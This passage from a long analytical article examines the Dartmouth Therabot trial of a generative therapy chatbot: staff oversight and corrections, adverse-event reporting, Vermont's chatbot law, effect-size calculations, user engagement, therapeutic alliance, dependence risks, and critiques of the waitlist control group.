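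Accounts differ on who read the conversations. Olisaeloka and colleagues write that clinicians supervised all the replies, The Mental Elf refers to "trained personnel", and Hepburn mentions both clinicians and researchers. Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, read everything for half of the trial. For the other half, it is safer to assume a mixed team.

Olisaeloka and colleagues call the Therabot trial's human oversight the most rigorous among the 21 systems they reviewed, most of which reported no human monitoring during use. That is a fair description of how complete the oversight was, but at least two other systems had stricter timing. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time, and therapists using ExpandXR, an augmented-reality program for exposure therapy, could end a scenario immediately.

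About 95% of the 106 people in the Therabot group, or 101 people, used it, and they sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total. If Therabot sent as many replies, and messages on both sides averaged 30 words (a guess), staff had about 1.6 million words to read. At 250 words a minute, one person could read them in a little over 100 hours, or about an hour per participant, though careful clinical reading would take longer. A team could manage that amount of text, but the timing was a strain because people wrote at all hours, often in the middle of the night when they could not sleep.

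### Fifteen safety contacts and thirteen corrections

Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. Only the 13 corrections were for mistakes by Therabot. The safety concerns had mainly to do with the participants, since people with depression sometimes become suicidal with or without a chatbot. Jacobson told Pushkin that Therabot had responded appropriately in these crises before the team followed up.

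Thirteen corrections in 26,000 user messages is about one in 2,000, or one for every eight users. If corrections occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a count of 13 is compatible at the 95% level with an expected number from 7 to 22, or a rate between one in 3,800 messages and one in 1,200. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because mistakes cluster. For example, a participant who asks about a rash may ask three more questions about it and get an answer to each.

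The 13 corrections must be the cases that staff thought bad enough to justify contacting someone, so they don't show that 1,999 out of 2,000 replies were good. The count would not include a reply that was merely bland or that suggested the wrong exercise. About nine in ten replies from an earlier model met the team's standard. At that rate, around 2,600 of the trial's replies would have fallen short. The trial's models were probably better, but even if only one reply in a hundred was poor, there would have been 260 poor replies.

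The best-documented of these failures was the medical advice Therabot gave to participants with symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease. The team contacted all of them and recommended that they see a physician. Jacobson considered all of Therabot's advice fairly reasonable. Still, a chatbot cannot examine anyone, and a person with an untreated infection who gets a plausible answer from an app may put off getting tested. The accounts of the trial do not break down the 13 corrections by type, so it is unclear how many involved medical advice.

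This failure also shows a gap in the software. The classifiers look for suicide, self-harm, violence, substance use and dangerous eating. A question about a genital sore fits none of these categories, so there is no reason to think it would have set off an alarm. The team found the failure because people were reading messages outside these categories.

Woebot Health's trial of its generative chatbot offers a rough comparison. According to Olisaeloka and colleagues, one classifier screened incoming messages, the model drew on a library of approved content, and a final set of classifiers checked each reply for hateful, sexually violent or self-harm language before the user saw it. The investigators recorded four instances of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. The trial lasted only two weeks and included people without clinical symptoms,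 so the difference between its four instances and Therabot's 13 is weak evidence about which system was safer. The trial does show that software can check replies before sending them without making the user wait for a person. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe no such filter on Therabot's replies, only a crisis-detection model that screened messages.

### Which harms are on record

Later papers disagree about whether the trial reported any adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another CBT chatbot, says the Therabot trial noted none. Olisaeloka and colleagues count the inappropriate medical advice among the adverse events the trial reported, and say it was one of only two trials in their review with a formal process for monitoring such events.

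The disagreement is mostly about what "adverse event" means. In drug trials, it means any unwelcome medical occurrence during the study, whether or not the drug caused it. By that definition, a participant's suicidal crisis would probably count even if Therabot handled it perfectly, while a bad reply that the participant ignored would not. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that none of the 21 studies they examined had defined adverse events for a generative chatbot. "No adverse events" is therefore hard to interpret, and it is hard to reconcile with the 28 times staff had to step in.

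The public accounts of the trial mention no death, suicide attempt or hospital admission. Jacobson told Pushkin that nothing alarming had happened in the main areas the team had prepared for. This is reassuring, but a table reporting zero for each type of serious event would be stronger evidence. Reporting is also incomplete in the wider literature. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no study that attributed a serious adverse event directly to a chatbot, but many studies did not report on such events.

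Even if no one in the trial was severely harmed, a trial of this size could not rule out a rate of severe harm that would worry regulators. If each user has a probability p of severe harm, the chance of seeing none among 106 people is (1 − p)^106. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.8%, so any rate below that is compatible with seeing no severe harm. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/n after n people without an event, at 95% confidence. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, a trial would need about 3,000 users and no severe harm among them. At that rate, about 1,000 people would be severely harmed in an app with a million users.

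The participants were also at lower risk than many people who might download such an app. The registration ruled out people in treatment for active suicidality, among others, and the trial also excluded people with severe depression, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues. The 15 safety contacts therefore occurred in a group that already excluded many of the people most likely to need one.

### The trial tested a supervised chatbot

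Everyone in the Therabot group had their messages read by a team that could also phone participants, so the trial's results reflect the chatbot and the team together.

Staff supervision matters a lot to the safety record. Without it, the participants involved in the 15 safety contacts would have had only a flashing button and the model's next reply, and nobody would have corrected the bad advice that some participants received. Some would have been fine anyway, but the trial can't be used to estimate how many, because staff intervened each time they saw a need. The absence of reported disasters is therefore evidence about Therabot under staff supervision, including Jacobson's at night, and only weak evidence about Therabot alone.

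Supervision may also have affected symptoms. A call from a concerned professional can help a person in distress, and only the Therabot group, not the waitlist group, could receive calls prompted by what they had typed. Such contact probably explains little of the average benefit, because staff contacted at most 28 people, about a quarter of the Therabot group, and most of those contacts were presumably short.

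Participants knew from the consent form that researchers would see what they wrote, which could have affected all of them. Some may have felt looked after or tried harder with the exercises, while others may have held back things they would have told a private app. These effects work in opposite directions, and the trial cannot measure either because it had no group that used Therabot without being monitored.

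### Plans for lighter oversight

In Dartmouth's announcement, Heinz said that no generative AI agent is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health, because it may run into such a wide range of dangerous situations. He said a study team has to be able to intervene, possibly at once, when a patient is in danger or the software responds badly, though the team had not seen this often.

The group nevertheless plans to have staff read fewer of the conversations. Therabot is supposed to help people who cannot get a therapist, and Jacobson told Hepburn that it has to scale up without increasing the rate of harm. Later trials will keep some human oversight but rely more on the risk classifiers, which he said had been working exceptionally well. For general use he expects even less human oversight, though "not an absence of oversight", he told Pushkin. Software would flag certain messages for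 people to review and act on. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend a similar approach because they doubt that staff could review every interaction in a service in ordinary use.

The first trial should have produced unusually good evidence on whether relying on the classifiers is safe. Because staff read every message, the team can count the dangerous ones the classifiers missed, which is impossible when people see only flagged messages. Jacobson gave Hepburn no figures for misses or false alarms, which would be more useful than his general assurance. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that the accuracy of crisis models is largely unreported across the field.

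False alarms matter more as the user base grows, because real emergencies are rare. A hypothetical classifier that catches 15 dangerous messages out of 26,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would page staff about 275 times, and only one page in 18 would be about a real emergency. A small team can cope with that for a trial. Over months, so many false alarms may lead staff to respond more slowly, and a company paying their wages will be tempted to make the classifier less sensitive.

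*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study of a different chatbot, used automated alerts to monitor conversations. Eight percent of participants set off at least one alert from a deliberately sensitive classifier. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert, and none was serious enough to require a phone call. The workload was manageable, but the study had excluded people with suicidal thinking, and its researchers warn that the workload could differ in a higher-risk group using the chatbot for longer.

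The group also needs a check on whether Therabot's replies stay within its role, because better crisis classifiers would not have caught the medical advice. It could now build such a check for medical questions, but the next unexpected topic would again go unnoticed unless somebody read at least a random sample of ordinary conversations. A 5% sample would have meant reading about 1,300 exchanges in the first trial. If the 13 corrected replies had been scattered at random, that sample would have had a roughly even chance of including at least one of them.

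According to Dartmouth's July 2026 announcement, Therabot Labs intends to release the system under clinical standards for monitoring safety and outcomes. The announcement did not specify how much of each conversation a human would read.

### Vermont's law and review before sending

Vermont has moved towards more human control with Bill H.816, which became law and took effect on 17 June 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Daisy Berbeco, told Valley News that stories of people harming themselves after talking to chatbots had prompted her to act. A supporter quoted in VTDigger's *What's AI's place in mental health care?* (2026) said the bill's main intent was "to prohibit independent AI therapy bots".

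The enacted text of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) forbids companies and other entities from offering mental health services to the public unless a mental health professional provides them. Professionals may use AI tools that comply with federal health-privacy law if they review and approve "any mental health services". Valley News summarizes the law as requiring a licensed professional to review AI-generated mental-health advice before it reaches a patient, but the word "before" does not appear in the review condition.

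Even so, the act is most naturally read as requiring review before a message is sent, since it makes little sense to approve a message the patient has already read. The act also defines these services broadly enough to include reassurance or empathy offered to someone in distress, so almost anything Therabot writes would count. A looser reading is possible, in which a professional approves a course of treatment with the chatbot and checks the transcripts later. The act's stated purpose, that AI systems should not deliver these services independently, could fit either reading.

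The reviewer does not need a licence. The definition covers physicians and psychologists, but also peer-support providers, psychotherapists without a licence, and "any other professional who provides mental health services", so a peer-support worker could approve replies that a psychiatrist would reject.

The Dartmouth trial would fail a strict test of prior approval, but it would probably still have been legal in Vermont because the act exempts studies approved by an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects. The restriction would apply once Therabot Labs offered the chatbot to the public. The act allows products that the Food and Drug Administration has authorized, if a professional prescribes or recommends them, but Heinz doubts that Therabot will ever get that authorization.

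Under the strict reading, a person would have to approve each reply while the user waited. At the trial's pace of about an hour per message, a conversation of ten replies would take about ten hours. To approve replies within a minute or two, around the clock, a service would need nearly as many trained people as a text-based counselling service, and the shortage of such people is the reason for building Therabot. Vermont's advisory council on AI must report by 15 January 2027 on how the state should regulate mental health professionals' use of these tools, and recommend changes to the law.

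## What happened to symptoms, use and trust in the chatbot

Depression, anxiety and weight concerns improved in both groups, and improved more in the Therabot group, at both four and eight weeks. The table shows how much each group's average score changed from the start of the trial, with standard deviations in brackets. A minus sign means fewer symptoms. Each row covers only the people who met the criterion for that problem.

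| Questionnaire | Week | Therabot | Waitlist | Gap in points | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9, 0 to 27) | 4 | −6.13 (6.12) | −2.63 (6.03) | 3.50 | <0.001 |
| | 8 | −7.93 (5.97) | −4.22 (5.94) | 3.71 | <0.001 |
| Anxiety (GAD-Q-IV, 0 to 13) | 4 | −2.32 (3.55) | −0.13 (4.00) | 2.19 | 0.001 |
| | 8 | −3.18 (3.59) | −1.11 (4.00) | 2.07 | 0.003 |
| Weight Concerns Scale (0 to 100) | 4 | −9.83 (14.37) | −1.66 (14.29) | 8.17 | 0.008 |
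| | 8 | −10.23 (14.70) | −3.70 (14.65) | 6.53 | 0.027 |

Nearly all of the gap between the Therabot and waitlist groups had opened by week four, while the app was still prompting people every day, and it lasted through the next four weeks without prompts. In those four weeks, depression scores fell by another 1.80 points with Therabot and 1.59 on the waitlist. Anxiety improved slightly more on the waitlist (0.98 points against 0.86). The gap in weight concerns narrowed by a fifth as the waitlist group began to catch up.

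Only the effect on depression may have grown between four and eight weeks, and by a trivial amount. The Mental Elf, which worked from the full paper, gives larger effects at four weeks than at eight for anxiety and weight concerns, and the differences in symptom scores follow the same pattern. Some readers have taken the results to show a growing effect, including Campbell, who in *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports a larger effect at eight weeks for all three conditions and calls this striking. The trial paper's abstract gives each effect size as a range, with the lower number first, and Campbell took the first number as the four-week result.

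Because the samples were small, the true gaps could be considerably larger or smaller. Assuming randomization split each symptom group evenly between the arms, the 95% confidence interval for the four-week gap is about 1.5 to 5.5 points for depression, about 0.8 to 3.6 for anxiety, and about 2 to 14 for weight concerns. By week eight, the interval for weight concerns almost reaches zero.

Making six comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, but the researchers seem to have corrected for this. The confidence intervals that The Mental Elf reports for anxiety and weight concerns imply uncorrected p values of roughly 0.0003, 0.001, 0.004 and 0.027. Holm's method, a standard correction, multiplies the largest p value by one, the next largest by two, and so on. Applying it to these four gives 0.001, 0.003, 0.008 and 0.027, which match the published values. The eight-week result for weight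 concerns is the weakest of the six, but it probably remains statistically significant after correction.

### Large or medium

The published values of Cohen's d range from 0.63 to 0.90. By the usual rule of thumb (0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large), most are large or very close to it. Jacobson called the effects "huge" in a Medscape story that Awesome Capital reposted.

Values of d calculated from the table above are smaller than the published figures. The simple calculation divides the difference between the groups by the pooled standard deviation of the changes, which is roughly the average of the two groups' standard deviations. For depression at four weeks, that is 3.50 divided by 6.08, or 0.58. The next table compares the results of this calculation with the published figures.

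| Symptom | Week | Published d (95% interval) | Odds ratio implied by published d | d by plain calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4 | 0.845 | 4.6 | 0.58 |
| | 8 | 0.903 | 5.1 | 0.62 |
| Anxiety | 4 | 0.840 (0.38 to 1.30) | 4.6 | 0.58 |
| | 8 | 0.794 (0.32 to 1.26) | 4.2 | 0.54 |
| Weight concerns | 4 | 0.819 (0.26 to 1.37) | 4.4 | 0.57 |
| | 8 | 0.627 (0.07 to 1.18) | 3.1 | 0.45 |

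The Mental Elf gives no values of d for depression, so the table uses the lower end of the abstract's range for week four, when the gap in points was smaller. The missing intervals for depression were probably a little narrower than those for anxiety, because more people met the criterion for depression.

Neither set of figures is a mistake. The researchers used a cumulative-link mixed model, which treats a questionnaire score as a position in an ordered list and does not assume that every step between scores is the same size. That is reasonable for a questionnaire like the PHQ-9, where the step from 4 to 5 may mean something different from the step from 19 to 20. Reduced to a single time point, the model is

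log [P(score ≤ k) / P(score > k)] = θ_k + βT + u_i

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a person scores k or lower. θ_k sets how common such scores are overall, and T is 1 for people with Therabot and 0 for those on the waitlist. u_i is person i's own tendency to score low or high, which the model can estimate because everyone answered the questionnaire several times. β is the treatment effect, expressed as a log-odds ratio, and the model assumes it is the same at every cutoff k. The full analysis must also account for time, since it compares how the two groups changed.

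To turn β into a d, the researchers used the formula

d = ln(OR) · √3/π

where OR is the odds ratio and ln(OR) is β. The model assumes that a person's answers scatter around their own level according to a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81. Dividing β by 1.81 therefore expresses it in standard deviations of that scatter. Running the formula backwards, a d of 0.845 means a log-odds ratio of 1.53 and an odds ratio of about 4.6.

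Someone with a 50% chance of scoring below 10 on the PHQ-9 at week four on the waitlist has odds of 1 to 1. With Therabot, the odds would be 4.6 to 1, a chance of about 82%. Someone with a 20% chance on the waitlist would have about a 54% chance with Therabot.

The published figures are probably higher mainly because the model uses a separate term, u_i, to account for some people being persistently more depressed than others. The remaining scatter is smaller than the full spread of scores, so the same benefit looks larger when measured against it. If lasting differences between people made up a little over half of the total variance on the model's scale, which would be unremarkable for a symptom questionnaire, a d of 0.845 would fall to about 0.58 when measured against the full spread. This is only an illustration, because the plain method uses questionnaire points, while the model uses only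 the order of the scores.

The choice of effect size matters when people compare Therabot with other treatments. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, pooled 15 studies using Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for sample size. They accepted studies that either reported an effect size or gave enough data to calculate one. Under that rule, a reviewer could enter Therabot's depression result as the 0.85 reported in the abstract or the 0.58 calculated from the abstract's means and standard deviations. Meta-analysts usually use the second method, so 0.58 is the safer figure to compare with other trials.

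On that basis, Therabot looks good but not exceptional. Campbell cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Linardon and colleagues covering 176 trials of mental-health apps. Apps that used chatbot technology had an average effect of 0.53 on depression (interval 0.33 to 0.74), close to Therabot's 0.58. Their average effect on anxiety was only 0.18, so Therabot's 0.58 stands out more there. The comparison is rough because the trials had different participants and comparison groups.

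Du and colleagues could not determine how well generative chatbots work as a class. They estimated an average effect of 0.41 for depression, based on three studies, and 0.71 for anxiety, based on five, but both intervals ranged from well below zero to above 1.5.

### The 51%, 31% and 19% figures

Most news readers saw the results as percentages. Dartmouth announced average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. A caption in the announcement describes these as improvements in Therabot users after eight weeks, so they appear to be reductions within the Therabot group, before subtracting the waitlist group's improvement.

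The announcement gives no starting averages, but they can be estimated from the reported falls to check the percentages. If a fall of 7.93 points is 51%, the Therabot group's depression score started at about 15.5. The same calculation gives about 10.3 for anxiety and about 54 for weight concerns. All three are plausible for people who qualified for the trial by scoring high. If 51% were instead the gap between the groups, the starting depression score would be only 7.3, which is too low for people selected because they were depressed.

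The waitlist group probably started at about the same level, because participants were assigned at random. If so, its symptoms would have fallen by the following amounts.

| Symptom at eight weeks | Therabot's fall | Waitlist's fall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 51% | 27% | 24 percentage points |
| Anxiety | 31% | 11% | 20 percentage points |
| Weight concerns | 19% | 7% | 12 percentage points |

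Depression symptoms fell by 51% in the Therabot group, but people on the waitlist improved more than half as much, so the comparison supports an effect about half that size. Dartmouth mentions the control group's results only for weight concerns. It says the Therabot group did significantly better, but not how much the controls improved.

The percentages are also a poor guide to which problem Therabot helped most. Weight concerns fell by 19% and depression by 51%, but at four weeks the two effects were nearly the same size in standard deviations. A percentage fall depends on how far above zero scores start, and the average weight-concern score started high compared with how much scores changed.

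### Five points for a person, 3.5 between groups

Jacobson says in the announcement that patients would probably notice the differences in their daily lives. For depression, one way to test this is the five-point benchmark on the PHQ-9. Therabot participants' scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points at four weeks, which is more than the benchmark, while the waitlist group's average fall was still below it at eight weeks, at 4.22 points.

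Therabot could have made a meaningful difference to some patients even though the average gap between the groups was only 3.5 points at four weeks. The five-point benchmark is for a change in one person's score, not for an average gap between groups. Everyone might have improved by an extra 3.5 points, or a third of the group might have improved by more than ten extra points each while the rest got no extra benefit, which would be a very meaningful result for that third.

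The share of people in each group who improved by at least five points is a more useful measure, but the published summaries of the trial do not report it. It can be estimated from the means and standard deviations if the changes followed a bell curve. On that assumption, about 57% of the Therabot group and 35% of the waitlist group would have passed the benchmark at four weeks, and about 69% and 45% at eight weeks. For every four or five depressed people given Therabot, roughly one more would have improved noticeably than if they had all been on the waitlist.

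The same estimate suggests that about one in six depressed people given Therabot had not improved or had worsened after four weeks, compared with about one in three on the waitlist. Averages don't show these people, who matter because the tool is meant for patients with no therapist to notice that the treatment isn't working.

For anxiety, which has no such benchmark, Dartmouth reported that many people moved from moderate to mild symptoms, or from mild symptoms to below the threshold for diagnosis. It did not say how many people improved this much, or how many on the waitlist did.

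### How much people used it

On average, Therabot users sent 260 messages, used the app on 24 days and spent just over six hours on it. According to The Mental Elf, one participant sent a single message and another sent 1,557. Days of use ranged from 1 to 60. A few heavy users can raise an average like this, so the typical participant may have sent well under 260 messages. The averages seem to exclude the roughly 5% of the group who never used Therabot.

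Several accounts, including the summary from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, place all this use within the four-week treatment period. That cannot be right for the day count, at least, because 60 days is longer than four weeks. The figures must run to the end of the eight weeks or slightly beyond. Dartmouth's announcement, which says people used Therabot for six hours "throughout the trial", fits this better.

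Six hours in four weeks would be about an hour and a half a week, but over eight weeks it is about 45 minutes a week, close to the weekly session of ordinary outpatient therapy. Jacobson compares the total to about eight therapy sessions, which is correct in hours. However, six hours of talking contains far more words than six hours of typing and reading. People speak at around 150 words a minute, or about 55,000 words in six hours. At 30 words a message, an average participant's whole exchange with Therabot came to fewer than 16,000 words.

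Jacobson said participants often started these conversations without waiting for a prompt, and he took this as a sign of a bond with the chatbot. A weekly breakdown would show how much people kept using the chatbot after the prompts stopped, but the published totals combine the two periods.

### What users thought of it

Participants rated Therabot on a scale where 7 was the best score. Overall satisfaction averaged 5.3. Ease of use scored highest, at 6.4, and intuitiveness, design and interface all scored around 5.5. Participants' ratings were 5.4 for feeling better after a session and 5.1 for whether they would use Therabot on their own.

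The lowest of these ratings, 4.9, was for similarity to a real therapist. If the scale started at 1, as such scales normally do, its midpoint was 4, so participants on average agreed only slightly that Therabot was similar. Dartmouth opens its announcement by saying that participants likened Therabot to working with a therapist. The average rating supports this, but participants agreed more strongly that the app was easy to use.

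According to The Mental Elf, few people skipped the satisfaction survey, so the scores don't come only from enthusiasts who stayed. But everyone in the trial had volunteered to try a chatbot, and the waitlist group had no chatbot to rate, so the scores don't show whether people would have liked a different chatbot just as much.

### The working alliance

Patients who report a strong working alliance with their therapist tend to do better. The trial assessed the alliance with a standard questionnaire, the short revised form of the Working Alliance Inventory. It measures how far patient and therapist agree on the goals and tasks of therapy, and how strong their bond is. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave Therabot an average score of 3.59, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

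The trial paper calls Therabot's average rating comparable to the norms from a sample of outpatients in psychotherapy. Those outpatients were not in the trial. Other researchers had surveyed them about their human therapists. Because people were not randomly assigned to a human therapist or Therabot, the two samples may differ in age, severity of illness, time in treatment and expectations of it.

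Dartmouth wrote that people could trust and communicate with Therabot to a degree comparable to working with a professional. MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025) went much further and said that trained AI bots can deliver therapy with as much efficacy as human clinicians, or more. The trial could not have shown this because it had no human-therapist group.

Therabot's 3.59 is also close to the score users gave Wysa, a chatbot that Campbell groups with the scripted ones. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, gave the same questionnaire to 1,205 Wysa users who had screened positive for anxiety or depression. Within five days of installing the app, these users gave it an average of 3.64, and the score rose among the 226 who answered again three days later. Some of the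 researchers worked for Wysa, and people who had already abandoned the app were presumably less likely to answer. Still, a chatbot can evidently get a score like Therabot's without composing its own replies, and without a hundred thousand hours of development or a full week of use.

People may form a real working relationship with software quite easily, which would be good news for digital therapy in general. Or the questionnaire, designed for human therapists, may measure something shallower when people fill it in about an app, such as whether they find it pleasant and relevant. The second explanation seems more likely for a score that people give within five days, but we can't tell from the trial which is true for Therabot.

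Participants' ratings of their alliance with Therabot varied widely. The standard deviation was 1.27 on a five-point scale, much higher than the 0.81 among Wysa's users. Scores one standard deviation either side of the average would be about 2.3 and 4.9. Some participants evidently felt very close to Therabot while others felt hardly any alliance, so the average described as "comparable to outpatient therapy" may fit few of them.

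Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy*, notes that patients in human therapy sometimes feel misunderstood or become angry with the therapist, and that working through such a rupture is part of how therapy helps. A chatbot can simulate empathy, but we don't yet know whether it can work through a rupture. An average alliance score cannot show whether users stayed allied with the chatbot after a disagreement or simply never had one. Therabot's designers did try to make it question users' beliefs, so there must have been some friction. The conversation logs might show what happened next, and whether the users who felt challenged came back the following day.

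### Attachment and dependence

Jacobson said the team had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend." He thinks people were comfortable with it partly because a bot would not judge them. The announcement presents this as a success, and it may well be one for someone too ashamed to talk to a person.

Dominic Candido, the psychologist who praised Therabot's basis in CBT, worries about the same behaviour. He told Valley News that access at any hour can make people dependent on having the tool available. He deliberately lets his own patients reach him in an emergency but not to ask a question, because CBT is meant to teach them to handle a bad evening with the skills they have practised. Someone who consults the chatbot every time may get through the evening without learning that they could have managed alone.

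Heinz accepts that users risk forming a real attachment to the bot. He said some users formed an alliance with it, and he thinks they were disappointed when the trial ended. His team now ends each study with a formal hand-off. He also noted that patients can become over-dependent on human therapists. That is fair, but a human therapist has office hours and can plan the end of treatment with the patient.

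The team also built safeguards into Therabot's design. Heinz said that the group never optimizes Therabot for engagement for its own sake, only for measures of wellbeing. Its avatar is deliberately a cartoon, friendly enough to talk to but hard to mistake for a person. When a user asks whether it is a real therapist, it answers that it is an AI agent trained by Dartmouth researchers. These choices guard against deception and the tricks that commercial apps use to keep people scrolling. They do less to address Candido's worry, because a person can know that something is a machine and still depend on it to get through the night.

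None of the trial's listed outcomes measured dependence. On average, people used Therabot about three days a week, which does not suggest compulsion, but an average can hide individual heavy users. One participant sent 1,557 messages, and may have been practising exposure exercises every day or may have been unable to stop asking for reassurance. Both would count as high engagement. To tell them apart, researchers would have to take the chatbot away and keep measuring symptoms, which should worsen in people who had come to rely on it but not in those who had learned to manage by themselves. The trial could not test this because the Therabot group kept its access until the last questionnaire.

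## How much of the improvement can be credited to the chatbot

Four weeks into the trial, depression scores had fallen 3.5 points more in the Therabot group than in the waitlist group. The chatbot's therapy may account for all or only part of that difference. The Therabot group also had the hope that comes with a new treatment, a daily reminder to think about their mood, and a research team reading what they wrote. The waitlist group had signed up for a chatbot but had not yet received one.

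### What random assignment takes care of

Random assignment rules out natural recovery as an explanation for the gap. It also takes care of regression to the mean. A depression score reflects both how depressed someone usually is and how the past two weeks happened to go. A cutoff lets in extra people who are having an unusually bad fortnight, and their next score tends to be lower even if nothing in their lives has changed. When scores are equally spread out on both occasions, the expected fall is

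(1 − r)(x̄ − μ)

Here x̄ is the average score of the people admitted to the trial, μ is the average of all applicants, and r is the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions. Suppose applicants averaged 10 on the PHQ-9 and r was 0.7. The people admitted, who averaged about 15.5, would then score about 1.7 points lower on their next questionnaire. That is more than half of the 2.63 points by which the waitlist group improved in four weeks. The 10 and the 0.7 are guesses, but the selection was certainly heavy. David Gratzer notes in his psychiatry newsletter that the researchers screened 1,707 people to enroll 210.

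Treatment outside the trial could distort the comparison in either direction. Random assignment spreads the 27% of participants already in treatment across both groups, but it does not control what people did afterwards. Anyone on the waitlist could look for a therapist, and if many did, the gap between the groups understates how much better Therabot is than no treatment. If Therabot persuaded some users to see a doctor, the gap includes the effect of the doctor's care. Meadows complains in The Mental Elf that the paper gives little information about treatment received during the trial. The distortion is probably small, because eight weeks is not long to find a therapist in the United States. Valley News cites a 2025 survey by the American Psychological Association in which nearly half of psychologists had no openings for new patients.

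### What it leaves mixed together

Expectation is harder to rule out. Everyone in the trial had volunteered to try an AI chatbot, and those who got one knew it. Expecting to improve can make people feel better, and it can also lead them to tick "several days" on a questionnaire where they would otherwise have ticked "more than half the days". In the symptom scores, either effect would look the same as a benefit from the therapy. An interviewer who did not know which group a participant was in could have guarded against overly favorable answers, but not against a real lift in mood caused by expectation.

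It is uncertain whether the lack of blinding inflated the results, or by how much. In *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten other chatbot trials that also lacked blinding. They cite evidence from earlier psychotherapy trials that self-reports do not necessarily exaggerate a treatment's effect, and they consider a lack of blinding a reason to doubt a result but not to dismiss it.

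Being on the waitlist could also have widened the gap between the groups by limiting how much people improved. Some may have felt let down, and others may have put off doing anything about their depression because they expected help soon. The waitlist group still improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks, but we don't know whether they would have improved more if they had never been offered a chatbot.

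Only the Therabot group received daily prompts, and Jacobson's earlier work suggests that these could matter. As a graduate student he wrote Mood Triggers, an app that asked people how they felt and tracked things like their sleep and steps. It had no human or AI therapist. About 50,000 people installed it in a year, and Jacobson told Pushkin that many said it helped them change and manage their symptoms, though there was no control group to compare them with. An app like Mood Triggers would still be a good comparison for Therabot, because it would show how much the conversations add to the habit of checking in on oneself.

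The gap in depression scores persisted after the prompts stopped at week four. This is only weak evidence against the prompts as the main cause, since a habit can outlast the reminders that started it. The result also includes any effect of attention from staff.

The participants were volunteers and, on average, well educated. This limits who the result applies to, but it does not bias the comparison between the groups, since both came from the same pool. It may also have made the expectation effect larger than it would be in a clinic, where a doctor might offer the chatbot to people who never asked for one and think the idea is silly.

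### The case against the waitlist

In a guest commentary for Gratzer's newsletter, John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who studies digital mental health, called the trial fascinating and said its researchers had done a fine job and been clear about their aims. But he objected to the control group, which got nothing. He argued that people who get something usually do better than people who get nothing, and that expectations and placebo effects can drive results, so any digital intervention will beat a waitlist.

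Torous supported this with trials that gave the comparison group something to do on a screen. In different studies, a countdown timer, a mood tracker and the game Tetris have worked as well as various digital mental health tools. He argues that a tool can easily outperform a waitlist and still work no better than a game.

He added that "nothing" is no longer a realistic alternative, because anyone with a phone can choose among thousands of free apps and websites and can now talk to a general AI system. He also cited findings that untuned chatbots may be more accurate than finely tuned ones, which makes it more important to test a tuned chatbot against a basic one. He took the publicity around Therabot as evidence that people have high expectations for chatbots and that trials therefore badly need to control for those expectations.

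The psychologist Linda Michaels, who chairs an advocacy group called the Psychotherapy Action Network, criticized the trial in *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter to the editor of MindSite News. She wrote that talking about one's problems usually helps, even to a friend, a pet or a journal, so a group that talked was bound to do better than a group that did nothing. She also objected that the person who developed Therabot had run the study.

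Michaels's last objection was to the outcomes the trial measured. People want symptom relief from therapy, she wrote, but according to two national surveys by her organization, they also want to get to the root of their problems, understand themselves, improve their relationships and think better of themselves. These gains take a long time and require a therapist they trust. Michaels agrees that more people need access to care, but she blames much of the therapist shortage on insurers, whose low rates and paperwork have driven therapists out of their networks.

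The point about friends and pets is weaker than it looks, because people on the waitlist had them too. It works only if Therabot got people to talk who otherwise would not have, and in that case the chatbot deserves some credit. Her point about outcomes fairly identifies a limit on what the trial measured, but she goes too far in writing that the measured variables "hold minimal meaning" for people who are suffering. The PHQ-9 covers sleep, appetite, hopelessness and thoughts of death.

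The complaint that the developers tested their own product is harder to answer. Developers normally run the first trial, and the public registration fixed the depression and anxiety measures before anyone enrolled, which left less room to choose measures that favored Therabot. But the developers also had direct contact with some participants, who then rated their own symptoms and may have overstated their improvement to be kind. Settling this would require a trial run by people with no stake in Therabot.

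### Why the team started with nothing

When an interviewer from Pushkin asked why the team had not tested Therabot against therapists, Jacobson said the first thing to establish was how it compares with "the absence of anything". The interviewer suggested that the bot only has to be better than nothing, because a huge number of people need a therapist and don't have one, and Jacobson agreed.

This is the right question for a person with no other options, who has no reason to care whether they feel better because of the dialogue or because of the hope that came with it. The waitlist is also a realistic comparison in one respect, since 40% of the psychologists in the survey that Valley News cites kept one.

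Torous would reply that people without a therapist still have ChatGPT. Jacobson partly concedes this, telling Pushkin that many people already use generative AI for their mental health, though it is less clear how many. In a University of New Hampshire survey from May 2026, also reported by Valley News, two-thirds of the state's residents used AI, but only 4% said they used it for therapy or companionship. So "nothing" may still describe the alternative fairly well for most people, at least in New Hampshire.

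A waitlist also makes a first trial affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a trial needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

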